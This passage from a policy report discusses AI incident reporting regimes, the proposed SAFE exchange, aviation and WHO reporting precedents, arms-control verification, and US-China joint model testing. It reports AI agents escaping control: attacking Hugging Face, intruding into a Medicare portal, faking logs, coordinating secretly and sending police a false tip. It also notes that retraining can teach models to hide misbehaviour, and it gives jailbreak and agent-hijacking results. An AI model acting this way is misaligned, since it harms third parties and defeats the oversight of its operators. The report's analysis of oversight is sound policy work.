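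The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose such incidents and fix them, calling this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But it named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts either. "Mandates" in the headline is therefore too strong, though a company that depends on government contracts might still find it unwise to refuse.

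On 16 October three federal agencies published more precise voluntary guidance. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both look like control incidents under this definition.

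If a criminal tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, however, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. This distinction helps engineers separate two different faults, but the victim suffers the same damage either way. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, in which case courts could give it more force than the agencies did.

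By 12 November the task force was still working on reporting standards and had become more interested in incentives. Officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Shorouk News. CNA instead describes the protection as covering banks, energy companies and other critical services that report attacks. In either version, a federal agency can promise to limit only its own enforcement, and can't stop a victim from suing or California's attorney general from continuing his investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

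Congress could settle the matter by law. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate on tracking AI incidents, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, but both chambers would have to pass it first.

### SAFE's deadlines

On 4 August an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The last deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", which members could probably cite for any incident.

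SAFE would accept reports of near misses as well as incidents, and no single vendor would control its findings. Its aim is to learn from incidents rather than assign blame, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. As a private exchange, it can promise confidentiality but cannot grant immunity, so a court could still order a member to hand over its report, and a regulator could still act on it.

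OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, but the table applies SAFE's deadlines to three of their incidents, on the assumption that the deadlines run from when the developer works out what happened.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare | Philadelphia police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent acted | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer noticed | 20 July | About 10 August | 28 September |
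| Report to SAFE due | 24 July | About 14 August | 2 October |
| Preliminary account due | 19 August | About 9 September | 28 October |
| What the developer did | Public statement on 21 July, technical report on 26 August | Email to the government on 10 September | Told police in early October |

OpenAI would have had little trouble meeting SAFE's deadlines for the Hugging Face incident. Its statement of 21 July might count as the preliminary account; if not, the technical report would have been a week late. But if the deadlines had run from the irregular activity in May, OpenAI would have missed all of them.

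According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company has apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A rule like SAFE's would have shortened a delay of 84 days by about four weeks.

A reporting deadline would have made almost no difference in Philadelphia, where an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and then told the police fairly quickly. Reporting deadlines can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, and may even encourage companies to look less carefully. To speed up detection, a regulator would have to require monitoring and check that somebody reads the logs.

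### From a report to a repair

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank in September 2026, starts from a simple observation. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, yet the public heard about the recent breakouts from researchers, companies and government testers. Kara concludes that existing rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or turned into better safety across the industry. His seven recommendations are easier to judge against the Hugging Face case:

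- **Include near misses.** The irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May might have qualified.
- **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** The agents attacked during an internal test, and one of the models hadn't been released.
- **Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases.** OpenAI could then not have chosen which dates and questions were off limits.
- **Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.** The public waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.
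- **Specify which data developers must keep.** This is essential when agents fake their own logs.
- **Test safe harbours.** A company that reported early and candidly would get some legal protection.
- **Require a repair plan, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons.** Investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's repairs at all.

The last recommendation would do the most to turn reports into fixes, but it would also take the most work. When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can issue a patch. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that there is often "no patch to issue" when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have. The same agent might behave well on one run and badly on the next.

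The federal guidance sensibly advises that, before restarting an agent, the developer should rebuild the environment from clean copies and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. It also warns against recovery methods that make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Retraining can have this effect, because a model penalised for getting caught may learn to hide its misbehaviour better.

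Other developers could run the same replay in their own test environments. SAFE's draft proposes publishing reusable tests and detection rules, which would help engineers more than written advice. An international registry could do the same and supply realistic tasks for the next joint exercise.

Someone also has to check the fixes. The Future Society's participants noted that AI safety institutes have most of the technical skill but no enforcement power, while regulators with that power often lack the skill. California's incident reports go to an emergency office. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is much less useful if it sits in a state agency with limited authority, and they criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing companies' internal assessments. The simplest remedy would be to let regulators borrow the institutes' engineers.

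### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation shows how much people will report when reporting is safe for them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

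The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts may call them with questions before removing names and other identifying details. The analysts alert the FAA, or whoever else can fix the problem, to urgent hazards and put selected reports in a public database.

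The reporter gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the breach was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots with a recent violation don't qualify.

By the mid-2020s NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year and had collected about two million. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It is harder to say how many crashes the reporting has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

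Denmark provides a cleaner comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, made the reports confidential, and protected people who filed them from punishment. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, it is unclear which mattered more, but the increase suggests that the combination works very well.

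Even a large number of reports doesn't guarantee a fix. Pilots had complained to NASA for years about helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport, but nobody had moved the helicopter route by January 2025, when a helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 on which helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there.

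An AI version would have trouble keeping reports anonymous, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. People in the industry would recognize the company in an account of 1,200 agents on a secret message board even if its name were removed. The trusted body could combine several incidents in one report, though this would delay publication. It could also take reports from individual engineers, whose names are much easier to hide than their employer's.

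### Twenty-four hours for an outbreak

Between states, the closest working system is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties. Since 2007 each has had to keep a national contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
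2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the state to confirm them.

The system can work quickly. In April 2009 the United States notified the WHO of a new flu virus in California, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later.

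The response to COVID-19 went much worse. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China picked up a public statement about pneumonia cases from the Wuhan health authorities' website. The WHO asked Beijing for details the next day and got its first substantial answer on 3 January. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor that same day for warning colleagues. Chinese scientists had already sequenced the virus, but its genome wasn't public until 11 January. The 24-hour rule had failed to get full information out of China. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, but many governments did very little for most of February.

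South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and the government promptly told the WHO. Within days, Britain, the EU, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. A health minister who saw this might reasonably wait a little longer before reporting a new variant.

The four questions would still suit AI better than California's definition. A company or government could ask whether an event was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether it could happen in other countries or with other models, and whether other governments would restrict the model if they knew. The Hugging Face attack was unexpected and could have happened elsewhere, which would have been enough to qualify it before anybody had settled whether the agents were deceptive. The visa applications would probably have qualified too. This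 rule would bring in a lot of minor cases at first, but the number should fall as recurring faults stopped being unexpected.

### Why a duty isn't enough

Whoever files a report bears most of the harm, while the benefit goes largely to others. A company risks bad publicity, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. A candid report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, that is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to read. Companies that volunteer information can also face more scrutiny than rivals that keep quiet. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and a frank account of its failures could be particularly damaging at such a time.

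A vague threshold makes it easier for a company to justify not reporting, because its lawyers can usually find a reading under which nothing reportable happened. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting an escape from a military laboratory would reveal a secret programme, and local officials may hide a failure from their superiors, as happened in Wuhan. No government admitted responsibility in the ruthenium case despite the nuclear accident convention, and Washington and Beijing will be tempted to stay silent too, even with a channel between them.

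Outsiders who find faults often keep quiet too. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that researchers lack legal protection and often don't know what to report or to whom. Some report a flaw to only one developer when it also affects several others. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every company concerned.

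Financial incentives could make developers more willing to report incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that companies pay a bond before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. It also recommends protection from liability arising from the reports. That protection should cover only the report itself, as it does in aviation, and not evidence that investigators find elsewhere. Otherwise a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it.

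Fear that someone else will disclose an incident may be as strong an incentive as any of these. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, nearly two months later. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident five days after the victim had made it public, but took 84 days to disclose the Medicare incident, which the victim had not announced. Two cases from one company don't prove much, but they are a good reason to collect reports from victims and users as well, as Singapore's pilot would, so that a developer can't assume it is the only one who knows.

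## Do shared findings change what governments agree to?

Ministers may do nothing even when a joint test gives a reliable result or a warning reaches every government that needs it. In the best-documented cases from arms control, shared technical work helped governments complete agreements they already wanted and influenced what those agreements covered. It seldom persuaded unwilling governments, and it sometimes gave opponents a better argument.

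### How a finding could persuade

A joint test could reveal a danger common to both sides. If American and Chinese testers watched AI agents from both countries ignore the same limit, neither government could easily blame the other's bad engineering.

A test could also correct a government's false belief about a rival. The government might suspect that the rival trains its models to attack foreign networks, then learn that the rival's developers are struggling to stop the models from doing so.

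Some exercises let governments practice enforcing an agreement before they make it. If each side hid a few forbidden training runs and the other's inspectors found them, both would know they could police a limit on such runs.

Shared findings also influence governments through the experts who advise or work for them, though this is the slowest effect. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what policy should achieve. Leaders turn to such experts when they are unsure what to do, and some of the experts end up in government jobs. Haas's best-known example was pollution in the Mediterranean, where marine scientists working through a UN programme gained influence in several governments, which then adopted stronger controls. It is hard to know how much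 the scientists changed those governments' policies, because a government that already cared about pollution would also be more likely to hire them.

Joint tests can also push governments apart. A precise score shows which country is ahead, and that country may decide it has too much to lose by stopping. Governments can also use a list of a rival model's failures to criticize the rival country in public.

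### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented. A government is considering a limit on AI development that would cost it 10 in lost growth and military advantage. Without the limit, it sees a chance p of a disaster that would cost 100. If the limit would remove the danger, the government accepts when

p × 100 > 10

so it needs to think that the chance of disaster is above 10%.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Cost of the limit | Decision |
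| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the joint test | 5% | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| The test reveals more danger | 20% | 20 | 10 | Accept |
| It also reveals a larger lead | 20% | 20 | 25 | Refuse |

The danger is the same in the last two rows, but the government learns it is further ahead than it thought, so it would lose more by stopping. It would now need to put the chance of disaster above 25% to agree to stop.

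The calculation also assumes that the rival complies. If the limit works only when both sides comply, and the government puts the chance of that at q, it accepts when q × p × 100 exceeds the cost. With p at 20% and a cost of 10, q has to be above 50%. A government that puts q at 40% refuses, because the limit is worth only 8 to it. An exercise showing that inspectors would catch cheating might raise q to 80%, making the limit worth 16.

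A larger lead makes a limit less attractive to a country that expects to keep pulling away, but a country that expects to lose its lead may want one. In April 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers thought that a lasting halt to nuclear testing, soon after the next American series, would preserve a technical superiority that the United States would otherwise lose.

### Geneva, 1958

There were other reasons to consider a halt to nuclear testing that spring. The Soviet Union had announced one on 31 March, days after finishing its largest test series so far, and people in many countries worried about radioactive fallout. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to let experts work out whether anyone could police a ban.

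The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's article *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. A single team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced four delegations from the Soviet bloc, but the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates did little except present papers.

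The experts agreed on a network of about 170 land posts and ten ships, with inspections of suspicious sites. They thought it would have a good chance of identifying underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. Eisenhower accepted their conclusions, and on 22 August he offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began. This was a very quick response to a shared finding, although both leaders had already wanted the experts to meet. The US Atomic Energy Commission responded by testing even more urgently before the suspension could begin.

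The experts had extrapolated their findings on underground tests from a single American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series, and their signals were harder to distinguish from those of earthquakes than the experts had expected. American seismologists concluded that the network would perform only as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five. James Fisk, who had led the Western team, told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

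The memorandum of that meeting also records the view that the United States would be in a much better position with the public if the talks broke down over controls rather than over the link to wider disarmament. The new data were sound, but they were also convenient for opponents of the ban.

The British and Americans gave the data to the Russians and suggested that experts study them, as the British prime minister told the House of Commons on 22 January 1959 (Hansard (1959)). Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out, and they refused to discuss the data for most of the year. When the two sides' experts met again late in 1959, they couldn't agree on what the data meant. Harold Jacobson and Eric Stein call the episode "a major reverse" in their history *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*.

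In early January, a panel of American scientists also looked for ways to improve detection without adding more staffed posts, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. The US government then spent far more on seismology, so the bad news of 1958 contributed to the better instruments that later negotiators relied on.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which the experts had disagreed about. By then both superpowers had resumed testing, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders into wanting some kind of agreement. The experts' work therefore explains the treaty's scope better than its timing. The nuclear powers moved most of their testing underground and continued at about one test a week for thirty years.

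Frank Press, a member of the American delegation in 1959, wrote in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test* that scientists had begun the talks to lay a foundation on which the diplomats could build. For underground tests, that foundation was data from one explosion. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical problems were discovered in the five years that followed. An AI agreement that relied on one test of one model would have the same weakness, made worse by how quickly models change.

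### Experts who waited for a thaw

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both blocs and had no say over whether to ban nuclear tests. The group kept working after American, British and Soviet negotiators let their own talks on a complete ban lapse in 1980 and the Reagan administration declined to resume them.

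Its first worldwide trial, in 1984, involved 37 countries, which mostly exchanged short summaries of their measurements. In the second, in 1991, participants sent full recordings, and four data centres tried to produce one agreed list of events. Reconciling the four versions was so laborious that the group planned to use a single centre. The third trial began in January 1995, a year after governments had started negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it became the prototype for the treaty's monitoring system. It showed the negotiators that such a network could work.

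Political changes, rather than the network, explain why governments were negotiating a test ban. The Cold War had ended, Moscow and Washington had paused their tests, and many countries without nuclear weapons wanted a ban in return for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The group had been ready to help for more than a decade before these changes. Its work also wasn't enough to bring the test-ban treaty into force, which had still not happened by the mid-2020s. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification.

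The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the U.S. Senate hadn't approved it, and American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. The accusation rested largely on a misunderstanding of geology. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's seismic waves than the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger on distant instruments than an American test of the same size.

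In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured a nuclear test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. Each side ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. This gave them a yield to compare with seismic estimates. In 1990 the two governments agreed on inspection rules that used both methods for a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none.

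This is the most encouraging of the old cases, because the experiment gave negotiators procedures that both sides had tried, and it probably reassured some senators. But Mikhail Gorbachev had already accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites under a treaty of December 1987, and the US Congress's technology office had concluded before the experiment that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The limit also required little of either government, since both had said in 1976 that they would respect it even without ratification. The experiment therefore raised q in the calculation when both sides already had little to give up by agreeing.

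### Biological inspections without a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In 1992 and 1993 government experts met in Geneva to examine 21 possible ways of checking compliance, and concluded that some could be useful, particularly in combination. This finding was enough to start negotiations on a verification protocol, but it was too vague to settle them, because equipment that makes vaccines can often also make weapons. Several countries ran trial inspections, but supporters and opponents of the protocol drew different lessons from them.

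By 2001 the negotiators had a complete draft protocol. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The new Bush administration was also turning away from other international agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Clearer findings might not have saved the draft, but they would at least have made it harder to argue that inspections would miss cheats.

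An earlier visit shows that a finding can have little effect when a government wants a different one. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet germ weapons programme, toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. He came home convinced that the United States no longer had such a programme, but by his own account, military officials wanted the delegation's report to conclude that it did.

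Findings about AI models, like those in biology, are more open to interpretation than seismic measurements. Two teams can measure an explosion's yield, but a model's skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so governments can accept the same score and still disagree about what it means. They would have less to disagree about if they tested whether an agent had crossed an agreed boundary.

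### Washington tests Chinese models alone

The United States has been publishing its own tests of Chinese models since 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The center is also responsible for assessing the state of international competition, so its tests serve both safety and rivalry.

In September 2025 the Center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the results would have been useful to any developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with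 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The Center also compared prices, counted downloads and measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's engineers could have learned of at least two security faults worth fixing from the results, even though the results were part of an argument against buying the product.

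The politics doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the Center has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from later that year, described growing depth in China's AI sector. The Center also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

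That test also put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, with the gap widening. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer models, and an independent index showed a fairly constant gap. The dispute is over the size of the lead, which raised the cost of a limit from 10 to 25 in the calculation. A joint test could settle it, but if the American figure proved right, Washington might become less willing to accept a limit.

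Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings on 23 July 2026 as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The tests used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

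| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping. This is dangerous because anyone can download the model. The American models were considerably more dangerous, though the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users get. A Chinese official could fairly read the table as a warning about American AI.

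CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates the Chinese government's first direct response to American accusations about how Moonshot had built Kimi K3. The ministry rejected the charge of distillation and the threat of sanctions, and claimed that some Chinese models had world-leading capabilities, but it didn't discuss the test. It accused Washington of "hegemonic behavior", then asked for more dialogue on AI.

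The two governments repeated this exchange in September, after three American security agencies formally made the distillation charges. China's embassy in Washington urged the United States to promote scientific exchange instead of politicising science, according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but remained willing to hold official talks on AI, The National Law Review noted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Twelve days later he announced that he had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents. Public accusations evidently don't have to end talks, at least when both leaders want them to continue.

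The tests show more sign of being useful in American politics than of affecting Chinese policy. The day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommends building an American alternative. It also finds that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may well be true of any frontier model, but a committee that believes it of Chinese models in particular would have little reason to change its mind if one passed the tests.

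China would have had to agree to the questions in a joint test. It would hardly have accepted the question about party narratives, but it might have accepted the one about hijacked agents, since Chinese companies use agents too. Working together also doesn't guarantee trust. Even after the Kimi K3 test, Washington asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, though it withdrew the request in October.

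### Did the breakouts lead to the alert channel?

US and Chinese leaders discussed an AI dialogue in May, so OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face in July can't have prompted the idea. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported on 11 July, before the attack was public, that the two governments had agreed to new AI talks after the May summit. Lim and Kok are more cautious, writing that the leaders discussed an official dialogue in May but didn't formalise it. Chow says that high-level concern had grown in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

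The breakouts may still have influenced what the talks produced. In May the two sides were planning a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. By 20 September, after the summer's escapes, Washington was proposing that governments notify each other of incidents. But people had recommended AI hotlines since at least 2023, so officials could have proposed one without the breakouts.

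Official explanations of the dialogue are too general to show much about what prompted it. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November that the dialogue should protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and Trump commented on "bad elements", but neither was more specific. None of the three named an incident in these remarks. Journalists and analysts have been more willing to link the dialogue to specific incidents. VOA, for example, presented the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of an Australian government portal as demonstrations of the risk the dialogue is meant to address.

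Relations between the two countries were also improving in other areas. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026, created a Board of Trade and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs. Two senior military commanders met in August, the first such in-person talks in two years, and a new working group on crisis communication held its first meeting on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments were already repairing other lines of communication, so they might have added one for AI even if the summer had been quiet.

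Some Americans want the dialogue because they could learn about China from it. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that talking gives Washington a view of China's successes and failures in AI. She asked why the United States would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reported. This motive is ordinary in diplomacy, but it also gives a Chinese delegation a good reason to withhold its most candid test results.

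Powerful models and a wider thaw in relations probably started the talks, and the breakouts probably pushed them towards incident notification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced the plan before the leaders met in September, so it didn't emerge from a conversation between Trump and Xi. The breakouts made the two countries' shared vulnerabilities much harder to deny. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires both sides to acknowledge such vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

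An alert channel also costs less than a limit, so it is easier to justify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 100, and that the channel costs 1 and would remove a tenth of the danger. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% values the channel at 0.5 and declines. If its estimate rises to 20%, it values the channel at 2 and agrees. The same rise would not justify a limit that costs 25.

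Victims, developers and American research groups made the breakouts public without a joint test, and Chinese officials could read the same accounts as everyone else. So even if the breakouts did influence both governments, they support publishing incidents more than testing models together.

### What would settle the question

Historians have useful evidence about 1958 because the State Department later published its internal memoranda. For 2026, the most useful papers would be dated drafts of the American proposal. If a June draft already described alerts about runaway agents, the attack on Hugging Face didn't inspire them. If the June drafts dealt only with criminals, and a memorandum from late July cited the attack as a reason to add alerts, that would be strong evidence that the attack changed the proposal. Chinese records matter just as much because someone in Beijing had to decide to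 accept it.

Other evidence will come sooner, when the two governments next quarrel over Taiwan or chips. If they suspend their military and trade talks but keep the AI channel open, that would suggest that fear of an accident matters more to them than the general state of relations. If they suspend all the talks together, the thaw in relations was probably the main reason they were willing to discuss AI.

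The organisers of a joint test could collect better evidence by questioning officials from each country beforehand. The officials would write down how likely they think a serious AI accident is, how far ahead or behind their country is in the AI race, and whether they would support a particular measure, such as a duty to warn within 24 hours. They would answer again after seeing the results, and a year later researchers would check what their governments had done. Officials might not be honest about their country's position, so a neutral host would need to keep the answers sealed. Changes in their estimates of the danger would still show whether they had learned anything.

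With a larger group, such as the International Network, the organisers could also give a randomly chosen half of the governments the results a month early. If those governments adopted the measure first, the results probably contributed to their decision. Ten governments would allow only a rough comparison, and even one minister passing the results to a government in the other half could invalidate it.
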